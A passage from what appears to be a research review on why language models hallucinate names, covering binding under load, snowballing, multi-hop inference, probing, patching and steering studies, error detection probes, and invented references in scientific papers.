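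To look for a reason, Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B lists of characters with one trait each. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe could read Alice's trait from the words about Bob as well as from her own. But the model's answer about who was tall changed only when the researchers replaced the vectors for Alice's words, not when they replaced those for Bob's. To answer questions about a person's trait, the model apparently uses only the words about that person, although it does use the copy in Bob's words for other tasks, such as working out who came after Alice. This retrieval may fail if two people have to share one word.

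The comparison controls for knowledge of the facts, since the models could answer when the same facts appeared separately. But Bogdan and Lindsey probed the models on different prompts from the ones that caused the failures, so they couldn't check whether the vectors at "Alice" and "Bob" were intact when the models confused the two.

### Whether the right pairing survives

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked inside models while they were making this kind of mistake. They paired eight nouns with eight actions, added 64 random tokens as a distraction and asked the models for the action paired with one noun. The pairings changed every time, so the models couldn't rely on facts from training. Accuracy ranged from 11% in a small Pythia model to 98% in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

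The researchers trained a probe to read the right action from the vector at the end of the question. Fourteen of the 16 models made enough mistakes to analyse. On the questions a model got wrong, the probe's median accuracy was 29%, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight actions at random. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about a different noun, the probe's answer generally changed to match, so it wasn't just detecting which actions were in the prompt.

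They then steered each model away from the answer it had given and towards the one the probe had read. This experiment used six pairs and a longer distraction. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. In one Pythia model it rose from 32% to 75%. The two models that were most accurate before steering gained two points or less.

The model therefore sometimes gets the answer wrong even when the right pairing reaches the last step, which is good evidence that the fault in those cases is downstream. In the typical model, though, the probe failed on about 71% of the errors. The pairing may have been lost at the noun or on the way to the final position, or it may have been present in a form that the probe couldn't read. Ravulapalli and colleagues didn't examine the vectors at the nouns.

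Load can also come from several values for the same name, as when a text says that Alice has moved repeatedly. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that models' accuracy at retrieving a value falls log-linearly with the number of updates, so each doubling lowers accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Because more updates also make the prompt longer, the study held prompt length fixed and varied how many items the model had to report. It attributes the decline to interference between values rather than to length.

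The right value seems harder to recover when a later instruction overwrites an earlier pairing. When Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this, the probe for one Pythia model did little better than chance on the errors. Telling the model that later instructions replaced earlier ones didn't help. Whether the right answer stays readable in the representation may therefore depend on the kind of load.

All these experiments put the facts in the prompt, so they are good evidence that models confuse names in a crowded text, but only indirect evidence about facts learned in training. The experiment with capital cities required both binding and recall, and swapping the labels disrupted only the binding.

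### Text the model has already written

After a model writes something false, the most probable continuation may be another false statement that agrees with the first. This effect is called snowballing.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues, 2023) describes how one error can lead a model to make others. One of its tests asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university, and the right answer was always no. If the question is about New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, and the model begins with "Yes", it then has to name a senator who fits, though none exists. It might name John P. Hale, who represented New Hampshire but attended Bowdoin College.

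The researchers then showed ChatGPT and GPT-4 their own false claims in a separate conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. This partly controls for knowledge, because the models could reject many of the claims when the claims didn't have to support an earlier answer. But it is often easier to recognise a false claim than to recall the true one, and the study didn't examine the vectors at the names. Snowballing explains why a model invented a senator after answering "Yes". It doesn't explain the "Yes" itself, because the models tended to answer yes or no before doing any of the work that the question required.

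Gekhman and colleagues found a link between hallucinations in a model's thinking and false final answers. This fits the account but is less direct evidence. The earlier error may have caused the later one, or the model may have made both errors because it knew little about the subject. A stronger test would insert a false statement into the model's text on questions it normally answers correctly.

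Long answers present a similar difficulty. *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) had models such as ChatGPT write biographies, split them into short claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Claims near the end were less accurate than those near the beginning. Earlier errors may have led to later ones, but biographies also tend to start with the best-known facts, such as a person's nationality and profession, and mention obscure details later. The end of a long answer therefore deserves more suspicion, but we can't conclude that the same claim becomes less reliable when a model makes it later, because the study didn't hold the facts fixed or examine the model's vectors.

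### Steps of inference

Some questions require the model to work out a name that the prompt doesn't mention. To complete "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", it has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in *Hopping Too Late*, including cases where a model could answer each step separately but not the two together.

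"Hopping Too Late" studied how language models complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". It found that the model first identifies John Lennon at the end of the song's title, in the earlier layers, and then finds his spouse in the later ones. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that would have added information about his spouse have already run, so the model can give the wrong answer.

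To test this, the researchers took a vector from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, so that the model had more layers left to process it. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one of these moves produced the right answer. The moves added no new information, so this is strong evidence that many of the failures came from timing. But the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each question and counted a success if any of them worked, so a single move could fix at most 66% of the failures.

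This study comes closest to meeting both requirements. It held knowledge of the separate facts fixed and examined the vector where the model computes the intermediate name. It didn't establish that this vector was as good as the one the model forms when "John Lennon" appears in the prompt, so a late or weak version of the name could still explain the failure.

Recent models do much better on simple two-step questions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to perfect on 50 such prompts. Longer chains of cause and effect remain difficult. In *HalluWorld* (2026), Liu, Gangal and colleagues tested models on small grid-based worlds with features such as fire, floods and pressure plates. The table shows how often four configurations gave false answers.

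| Model | Reading what is in view | Remembering earlier views | Predicting what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with thinking | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 1.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without thinking | 3.7% | 3.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.9% | 39.0% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.5 almost never misread its surroundings, but its error rate for predictions was only about six percentage points below that of the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Thinking didn't help Claude Opus 4.6 with predictions, although it can help models recall facts. The number of steps may not be the only reason for the prediction errors, because some of the harder tasks included notices that contradicted what the model had seen. Liu and colleagues asked about objects in a grid rather than names, and they measured only the answers. Their results therefore show that inference is still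 a source of error, but not how it affects a name.

### A possible limit on capacity

If load causes errors, a model might have a fixed amount of room for what it is working on. The best evidence for such a limit comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examined Anthropic's Claude models. The paper measured how changing a model's vectors affects its chance of producing each token, now or later, and averaged the effect over many texts to get a direction for each token in the vocabulary. A vector that contains the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to mention soccer at some point, even if the next word is unrelated.

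In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once, judged against random directions. They accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's vectors. Several directions can represent one idea, so the limit isn't the same as 25 names or ideas. After the model read the single word "shark", for example, related words such as "whale" and "ocean" were also active. After it read a list of eight animals, animal words in general dominated, which might mean the category had begun to displace the individual items.

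When the researchers removed the ten most active of these directions across a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, but performance on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, dropped below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the directions hurt performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that writing the steps down reduces how much the model has to hold internally.

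These results show that the model needs this limited set of representations for some kinds of recall and inference. They don't show that the model names the wrong person when a prompt fills their limited capacity, because removing representations is different from overloading them. To test this, researchers would have to take a fact the model knows, raise the load and compare the vector at the same name before and after. Load has been shown to raise errors, but none of the studies of competing names, earlier text or inference made this comparison, so they don't show that the representation of the name stays intact under load.

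## What internal measurements show about where an error begins

Researchers mainly disagree about whether a wrong answer is already determined when the model processes the subject's name or develops later. They can't tell from the model's answers alone, because an invented birthplace looks the same wherever the error began. Yu and colleagues concluded from internal measurements that the same models make both kinds of error. Other researchers have found signs of errors at very different depths, some in the first eighth of the network and some only in the second half. These findings differ partly because the researchers' methods detect different things.

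### What each method can establish

Suppose again that a model says Michael Jordan plays baseball. A probe on the vector at "Jordan" might still predict basketball. That would show that the information is present at the name, but not that any later layer uses it. If the probe failed, the information might be missing, or the model might store it in a form the probe can't detect.

Jiang and colleagues used a logit lens, which ranks the vocabulary after each layer. The same method could show where "baseball" overtakes "basketball". But early layers don't have to store information in the form that the output uses, so a word may become readable long after earlier layers have in effect determined it.

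Patching gives the most direct evidence, but a successful patch shows only that the error began no later than the patched point. For example, copying the vector at the final position after the last layer always restores the answer, wherever the error began, because that vector determines the output. A successful patch at the name is more informative because it shows that the later layers can produce the right answer from a good vector.

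In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far a readable signal can differ from one that the model uses. They told the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true, and examined a probe that detects truth in the model's vectors. They split the vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features once by how closely their directions matched the probe's and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

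Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Most of the features that best matched this probe had little effect on the answer. Even the shared features didn't control truthfulness itself. In one test, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", without making the model more accurate.

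*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a probe that detects corrupted values, such as a number in the wrong unit. Replacing the corrupted value reduced the probe's firing rate from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy didn't improve in proportion.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 trivia questions. In some of the larger models, a probe could weakly predict an error before the model began its answer (AUROC 0.63 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters). But steering along a probe's direction corrected no errors in any model at any of the six strengths tried.

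The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or steering one layer at one position may be too weak to change the answer. Steering corrected none of the Qwen model's errors, which points slightly towards weak steering. The model made about 180 errors, and a disturbance large enough to change its answers should have corrected a few of them by luck.

### Detecting invented names as the model writes them

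In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag false names, dates and references as a model writes them. They asked five models for long, detailed answers, including biographies, lists of references and accounts of court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names and other specific items and searched the web for each one. The researchers counted an item as hallucinated unless Claude found support for it.

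These labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. An obscure but real person could count as invented if the search found nothing.

The simplest probe reads the vector $h_i$ at each token from a layer about 95% of the way through the network, and turns it into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated item:

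$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Training determines $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year. The researchers also trained a version with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers.

The table gives AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B for the probes and for measures of the model's uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and perplexity measures how low a probability it assigns to its own text. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

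| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Simple probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The researchers didn't use HealthBench or MATH to train the probes. The mathematical answers contain no distinct names to flag, so the probes apparently detect something broader than invented names. But in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the simple probe did slightly worse than the best uncertainty measure on trivia and mathematics. Roy and colleagues also found that confidence in the output predicted trivia errors better than probes did in their five largest models. They trained each probe on a few hundred questions, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers to train their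 probes for the two Llama models. A probe's low score may therefore reflect too little training data rather than a missing signal.

Probes with high scores still make many mistakes. The LoRA probe for the 70-billion-parameter model caught 72% of the false items in LongFact at a setting that also wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. If one item in ten were false, more than half of the items it flagged would be true. The researchers also used probes to stop a model before it finished a doubtful answer. They estimate that reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way would also lose about half of the correct answers.

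Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same data to train a more flexible probe on a Qwen model. They report an AUROC of 0.95 on LongFact, compared with 0.90 for a simple probe. But their accuracy column repeats the AUROC figures to four decimal places, which suggests a mistake in the table. A flexible probe is also harder to interpret, because more of the separation between true and false may come from the probe itself.

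By the time a model has written an invented name, its vectors usually contain some sign that the name is false. That sign doesn't show where the error began. The probes measure a late layer at the tokens of the answer, after the model has chosen them, so the sign could be a result of the mistake.

Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model could detect false names in another model's writing, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's text. A model reading another's text hasn't gone through the process that produced the error, so the probe must be detecting something about how the finished text looks to a reader, such as an unfamiliar name or an unlikely date. This makes it more likely that probes rely on the same cues in their own model's text.

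The method also works better on some errors than others. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can link two real names incorrectly, leaving no invented name to flag.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about wrong links between real names. It argues that internal signals mostly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. One of its examples is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association would help a model answer where he taught law, but it could also lead the model to say he was born there.

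Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 incomplete sentences based on Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. Otherwise they called it unassociated, meaning that the answer depended little on the name.

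Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors were 16% of all errors, but this share depends on the cutoff, which is strict enough that some correct answers would also fail it. Associated errors were more common among famous subjects. In the group with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. In the group with the fewest views, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors.

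The researchers then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROC scores below are for Llama.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors at the subject name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the final position to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
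| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five signals detected unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. Training Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors gave a similar result. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

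This is good evidence that a single detection score can hide a large weakness. The evidence is weaker that associated errors and correct recall use the same mechanism, because the researchers selected these errors for their strong dependence on the name. In a further check, corrupting the vectors at the name or at the final position also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. But those vectors lie on the same route that the selection test blocked, so an answer that depends heavily on attention to the name will usually depend on the vectors at the name too.

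For unassociated errors, the results fit an upstream fault. In the middle layers, the vectors at the name were about 5% shorter than for correct answers, and less information passed from the name to the final position. But page views alone separated these errors from correct answers almost as well as the vectors did, so the probe may mostly be detecting that the subject is obscure. The probe can't show whether the model never learned the fact or represents the name badly.

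Associated errors could begin upstream or downstream. The vector at "Obama" evidently contains Chicago, but Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether it also contains Honolulu, his actual birthplace. If it does, the error is downstream, where the model selects the wrong city. Otherwise the error is upstream, even though the name is famous and its vector is strong.

These low scores don't necessarily conflict with Obeso and colleagues' high ones. If most invented names in long answers are unassociated errors, a probe could score about 0.9 overall while missing most associated errors. Their trivia scores are harder to explain this way, because a wrong answer to a trivia question is often a real name. A larger model and more training data may have helped their probes. Testing those probes on each kind of error separately would show whether they detect associated errors better.

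### Early and late signs of an error

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the earliest signs of error. The study tested Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes in sound as well as text. The model answered multiple-choice questions about recordings, once from the sound and once from its own written caption. For example, it identified a roar as a lion's from the sound but answered "wolf" from the caption.

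On 73 clips, the model answered correctly when given the sound but incorrectly when given the caption. Fan and colleagues used a layer-by-layer readout to find where the wrong answer first took over in the caption runs. The median point was 12% of the way through the network, or about layer 6 of 48. The wrong answer took over within the first fifth of the network in 59% of cases, and before the output layer in 85%.

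There are three reasons not to apply this to factual recall. The captions had lost the sound that identified the right answer, so the model was missing information rather than failing to recall it. The wrong answer was also one of the options in the prompt, which may be partly why it was readable early. Finally, Fan and colleagues warn that readouts from early layers are noisy.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, found much later signs in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. At each layer, they used a sparse autoencoder to convert the model's vector $x$ into features and measured its squared distance from the average for true outputs:

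$$E = \lVert \mathrm{SAE}(x) - \mu_{\text{true}} \rVert^2$$

On average, false and true outputs had almost the same value of $E$ in layers 0 to 22. The gap grew about 20-fold between layers 23 and 35 and stayed large in the remaining layers.

The sharp rise may exaggerate how suddenly the outputs diverge. Vectors tend to get longer in later layers because every layer adds to them, and squaring the distance magnifies the effect. If every feature became 4.5 times as strong, the squared distance would grow about 20-fold, even though false and true outputs still differed by the same proportion.

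Chen and colleagues' results show that earlier layers already contained some information about whether an output was false. A classifier that used only features from layers 0 to 12 separated false from true outputs with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.93 for layers 23 to 35. On trivia questions from a different dataset, the scores were 0.73 and 0.80. False and true outputs can therefore be distinguishable even when the average gap between them is near zero.

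A late difference can also have an early cause when researchers measure at the final position, which contains little about the subject until attention copies information from the name. If the name's vector is faulty from layer 5 and the copying happens around layer 20, researchers will see nothing unusual at the final position before layer 20.

In Cheang and colleagues' data, for example, the early-layer vectors at the final position pointed in similar directions across prompts, whether or not the model answered correctly. From the middle layers onwards, they spread apart much more for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors. At the name, however, the vectors for unassociated errors were already shorter than those for correct answers in nearly every layer.

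Ferrando and colleagues found a familiarity signal at the name that levelled off a third of the way through Gemma 2 2B. Nguyen and colleagues, who measured just before the answer, found that components favouring abstention tended to come later. The different measurement positions may explain these results, and the signal and the components could belong to successive stages of one process. Competing associations can also build up gradually. In the example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, the model moved towards Elon Musk instead of Elon Ganor as associations with Musk grew stronger across the layers.

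Late layers can differ between correct and incorrect runs without being a place where the error can be repaired. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that late layers strongly favoured the wrong token in incorrect runs. But when the researchers copied vectors from correct runs into one layer at a time, no layer or group of layers stood out as restoring the right token.

An early sign doesn't make an error certain either. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) ran each of 61 prompts through a small Qwen model 20 times, sampling the tokens at random. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two right answers and at least two false ones. The vectors for a prompt are identical in every run, so the differences must have come from the random choice of tokens. They nearly always began with the first token of the answer.

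The prompt still affected the odds of an error. A vector at the end of the prompt predicted how often the model would hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.78. Some of this probably reflects the type of prompt, since the set mixed ordinary factual questions with false premises and invented scientific effects. But the experiment shows that a prompt can make an error likely without determining whether it happens.

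Akarlar also patched vectors between right and wrong answers to the same prompt. At the best layer, patching in a vector from a right answer corrected 33% of wrong answers, compared with 10% when the model answered again without patching. Patching in a vector from a wrong answer made up to 88% of right answers wrong. Akarlar concludes that a model can easily start hallucinating but has difficulty recovering.

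The experiment lacks a control needed to support that conclusion. Akarlar tested unrelated vectors only on wrong answers, but they might have spoiled many right answers too, since the model usually failed to answer these prompts correctly anyway. Each patching rate comes from just 24 trials on eight prompts, and the rate without patching comes from 48 trials. Akarlar patched the vector at the latest token of the answer, so the results don't test the vector at the subject name.

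These depths shouldn't be combined into one estimate of where hallucinations begin. Losing a sound, inventing a scientific effect and failing to recall a birthplace may be different kinds of failure, and layer 6 of an audio model doesn't correspond to any particular layer of Gemma. A fair comparison would measure the same errors in the same model at both the name and the final position.

### An experiment that could decide the question

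A stronger test would keep the fact the same, vary the name and the load separately, and patch the vector at the name. The fact could be that Stan Coveleski was a baseball player. The question would use either the correct spelling, which the model handles well, or "Covaleski", which it doesn't. To vary the load, the question would appear with either neutral filler or an equal length of text about other people and their occupations.

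Researchers would first have to confirm that the model has learned the fact. Kim and colleagues count knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under any condition they test, including a reworded question. A single correct answer could be a guess, so this experiment should require correct answers across several wordings and repeated attempts.

For each failure, the researchers would take the vector at the last token of the name from a successful run, with the familiar spelling and low load, and copy it into the failed run. They would need to try several layers, because a patch would fail if it came after the model had extracted the information at the name. Fan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed the sound from ten clips and then patched the sound's vectors back in. Patching the early layers restored the right answer in all ten cases, and patching the middle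 layers restored it in nine. Patching the last fifth of the network restored it in none, apparently because the model had already used the information. The researchers should also patch in the vector for a different well-known person, to check that the effect is specific to Coveleski.

The table shows what a simple version of each account predicts. "Repaired" means the patch restores the right answer. The answer for the familiar name under low load is always right, because the researchers would select facts that the model answers correctly in that condition.

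| Account | Familiar name, low load | Unfamiliar name, low load | Familiar name, high load | Unfamiliar name, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model never learned the fact under this name | Right | Wrong, repaired | Right | Wrong, repaired |
| Model represents the name poorly | Right | Wrong, repaired | Right | Wrong, repaired |
| Model mistakes the name for a known one | Right | False answer instead of abstention, repaired | Right | False answer instead of abstention, repaired |
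| Name's vector holds the fact, but extraction fails | Right | Wrong, not repaired | Right | Wrong, not repaired |
| Right answer reaches the final position but loses | Right | Wrong, not repaired | Right | Wrong, not repaired |
| Load damages the name's vector | Right | Right | Wrong, repaired | Wrong, repaired |
| Load disrupts later steps | Right | Right | Wrong, not repaired | Wrong, not repaired |

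Patching in a good vector can't by itself show whether the model never connected the fact with the name or represents the name badly, because the vector supplies the fact in both cases. If the test uses a misspelling instead of an alias, a missing fact is less likely to be the cause. If the model mistakes an unfamiliar name for a known one, copying only the familiarity signal should change how often it abstains without making its answers more accurate. Researchers could distinguish failed extraction from a wrong final choice by checking whether the right answer reaches the final position.

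This experiment can't test facts that the model never learned under any name, because there would be no successful run to copy from. Researchers could study such facts by training a small model on invented people, so that they know exactly what its training data contains.

Real errors will probably have more than one cause, so it matters how much accuracy the patch restores. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time with the familiar name and low load, 75% with only the name changed, 80% with only the load raised, and 45% with both. If the two effects added up, the last figure would be 60%, so load would be lowering accuracy more when the name is unfamiliar. If the patch raised accuracy from 45% to 80%, it would have removed the effect of the name but not the effect of load, which must act later. If accuracy rose to 95%, load had been damaging the vector at the name.

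A simpler check uses word order. Text that comes after a name can't change the vector at that name. If the other people appear only after Coveleski, and the model then gets his occupation wrong, load must have caused a fault downstream of that vector. The question would have to refer to him without repeating his name, which would itself make the task somewhat harder.

Researchers have already done much of the low-load comparison. Che and Li took questions that used a rare abbreviation for a video game and copied in the whole vector for the game's common name. This recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, which suggests that errors on unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B begin upstream, before the model uses the name's vector to answer.

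Under high load, the best evidence comes from the end of the prompt. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested prompts with competing values and trained a probe on the last layer, using only trials in which the model had chosen a wrong value. The probe identified the right value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. A probe that only detected which values were in the prompt would also beat 2%, so the comparison with chance overstates the result. Ravulapalli and colleagues controlled for this in their own test and corrected some errors by steering at the final position.

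These results suggest that many errors under load arise downstream, but the right answers in these experiments came from the prompt rather than from facts learned in training. None of the experiments copied a good vector for a name into a high-load question about a learned fact, so they don't show whether load damages the representation of a familiar name.

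## Whether names go wrong for reasons of their own

Names appear in many of the best-known hallucinations and in most of the experiments on where in the model errors begin. Names may be unusually hard for models, or models may get every kind of rare detail wrong, and people notice the wrong names because names are easy to look up.

One view is that proper names are a distinct problem. A name is an arbitrary label, so a model can't infer it from other facts about the person. Most names appear rarely in training text, they share parts with other names, and one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. Another view is that names fail like any other rare detail, but the errors are easier to notice. A reader can disprove an invented paper in a minute but may miss a slightly wrong account of a real one.

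A birthday has nearly all the properties that supposedly make names difficult. It is arbitrary and rarely repeated, many other people share its day and month, and one wrong digit makes it wrong. The singleton argument applies to both birthdays and names. An intermediate position is therefore that models have trouble with arbitrary labels of any kind. The three positions lead to different predictions about details that appear in training text as often as a particular name does.

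| Type of detail | If names are special | If arbitrary labels are special | If only rarity matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and other numbers | Fewer errors than names | About as many | About as many |
| Common nouns | Fewer errors than names | Fewer | About as many |

A fair test would also have to allow for answers that are correct by chance. A model that can estimate when someone lived has a reasonable chance of getting the birth year right, but almost no chance of producing a rare surname by luck.

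### The closest comparisons

No study seems to match names, dates, numbers and common nouns for frequency and compare their error rates. In the closest study, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. They report results for answers of at least two tokens, since otherwise the hint would be the whole answer. The hint corrected between 40% and 50% of errors in 13 of the models, and between 22% and 33% in the three weakest.

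Giving the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 only the first token of the answer corrected more errors than all longer hints combined. This is evidence against the idea that models get names wrong mainly because names have many parts to get right. If each token carried a similar risk of error, the mistakes would be spread along the length of the name. Nearly two-thirds of the answers in these tests were people, places, organisations or creative works, and a model that started correctly could often finish correctly.

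The hint also supplies information, since anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and gave the model, for each question, the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's. They used questions where the right token wasn't among the model's likely choices, and compared tokens to which the model had assigned about equal probability. The four models continued more confidently from the right token on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

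In a similar check on pairs of questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was more confident when given the right tokens for 64% of the pairs about dates and 81% of those about creative works. We might expect the opposite if names were uniquely hard. But the check measures confidence after a hint, not how often the model makes mistakes, and the researchers didn't match the answers for frequency. The first token of a title may also reveal more of the answer than the first token of a date.

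Models can have trouble with common nouns too. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 objects and asked for the noun. He also gave them the noun and tested whether they could choose the right description from four.

| Model | Produced the noun | Failed, but chose the right description | Failed both tests | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 30 | 65 | 27 | 78 |
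| SmolLM2 1.7B | 148 | 33 | 5 | 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 138 | 39 | 6 | 17 |

A model can therefore connect a common noun with its meaning and still fail to produce the noun. This may be another case of recall that works in only one direction, since dictionaries put the word before its definition. The study didn't include proper names, so it doesn't show whether models would have done worse on them.

The best evidence that names are a distinct problem comes from Kaplan and colleagues. They found that teaching a model about invented places disrupts facts it learned earlier when the places have realistic names, but hardly at all when they have random codes. Similarity between names can therefore cause errors that rarity alone doesn't explain. But dates resemble one another at least as closely as names do, so this result fits the intermediate position just as well.

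### Why people find names hard to recall

Psychologists have compared how well people recall the same word as a surname and as an occupation, but this comparison is missing for language models. In 1987, McWeeny and others taught people the surnames and occupations that went with unfamiliar faces. Some words, such as "Baker", could be either, and people found these harder to recall as surnames. Spelling and sound can't explain the difference, since they were the same in both cases. A common explanation is that the occupation "baker" brings to mind bread, ovens and early mornings, while the surname has no such connections.

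In 1991, Burke and others studied tip-of-the-tongue states, in which a speaker knows a word but can't produce it. These states often involve proper names. Sok and colleagues summarise the theory that the meaning is available but its connection to the sound of the word is too weak. Several related ideas can help a speaker find a common noun, but a person's name may depend on a single link.

Hearing the first sound of a word often helps people recall it, and Sok and colleagues modelled their hint on this. Language models are fairly similar to people here. They too can fail to produce an answer but complete it once they have the beginning, and they often recognise answers they can't recall. The models could also correct many of the errors that the hint corrected without it. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoned in writing and had 16 attempts at each question, it reached the right answer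 at least once for 77% of them.

But a token can be a whole word, which reveals much more than a first sound. The hint raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 20 percentage points in English but only 9 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. So some of the benefit must come from the information in the hint.

The difference between people and language models that matters most for hallucination is that people usually notice when a name escapes them. They may say that it begins with "P" or that they will remember it later, whereas a model often writes a different name with no sign of difficulty. Theories of human naming may therefore help explain why the right name is missing, but not why a model presents a wrong one as fact.

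It is also unclear whether models, like people, find the surname "Baker" harder to recall than the occupation. Researchers could train a small model on invented people, using the word as a surname for some and an occupation for others, equally often and in similar sentences. If the model recalled the occupation more reliably, rarity couldn't be the reason. They would have to control for the surname's capital letter, which can change the token, and for how easily the model could guess an occupation.

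### Invented references in scientific papers

References are unusually easy to check because a paper with a given title either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold research that mostly hasn't been peer reviewed, and from PubMed Central, which holds journal articles.

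The researchers searched for each title in two large databases. They used a language model to remove items that weren't academic works and to correct titles that their software had misread, then looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar. Some real works still had no match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how often this happened before language models came into wide use and counted only the later increase above that rate as hallucinations.

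| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had a few false references among many real ones. The excess was larger in fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), though it could have other causes.

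These rates don't show how often models invent references, because authors may remove some of the invented ones before submitting a paper. Tests that ask a model for references directly give much higher figures. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated.

The study also doesn't show that models make more mistakes with names than with other details. Zhao and colleagues chose references because they are easy to verify. They think papers citing real works for claims those works don't make is a more common problem and harder to detect. If they are right, the errors people notice most are not the most frequent ones, which is what the second view predicts.

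### Invented software packages

Programmers often install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name for programmers to install.

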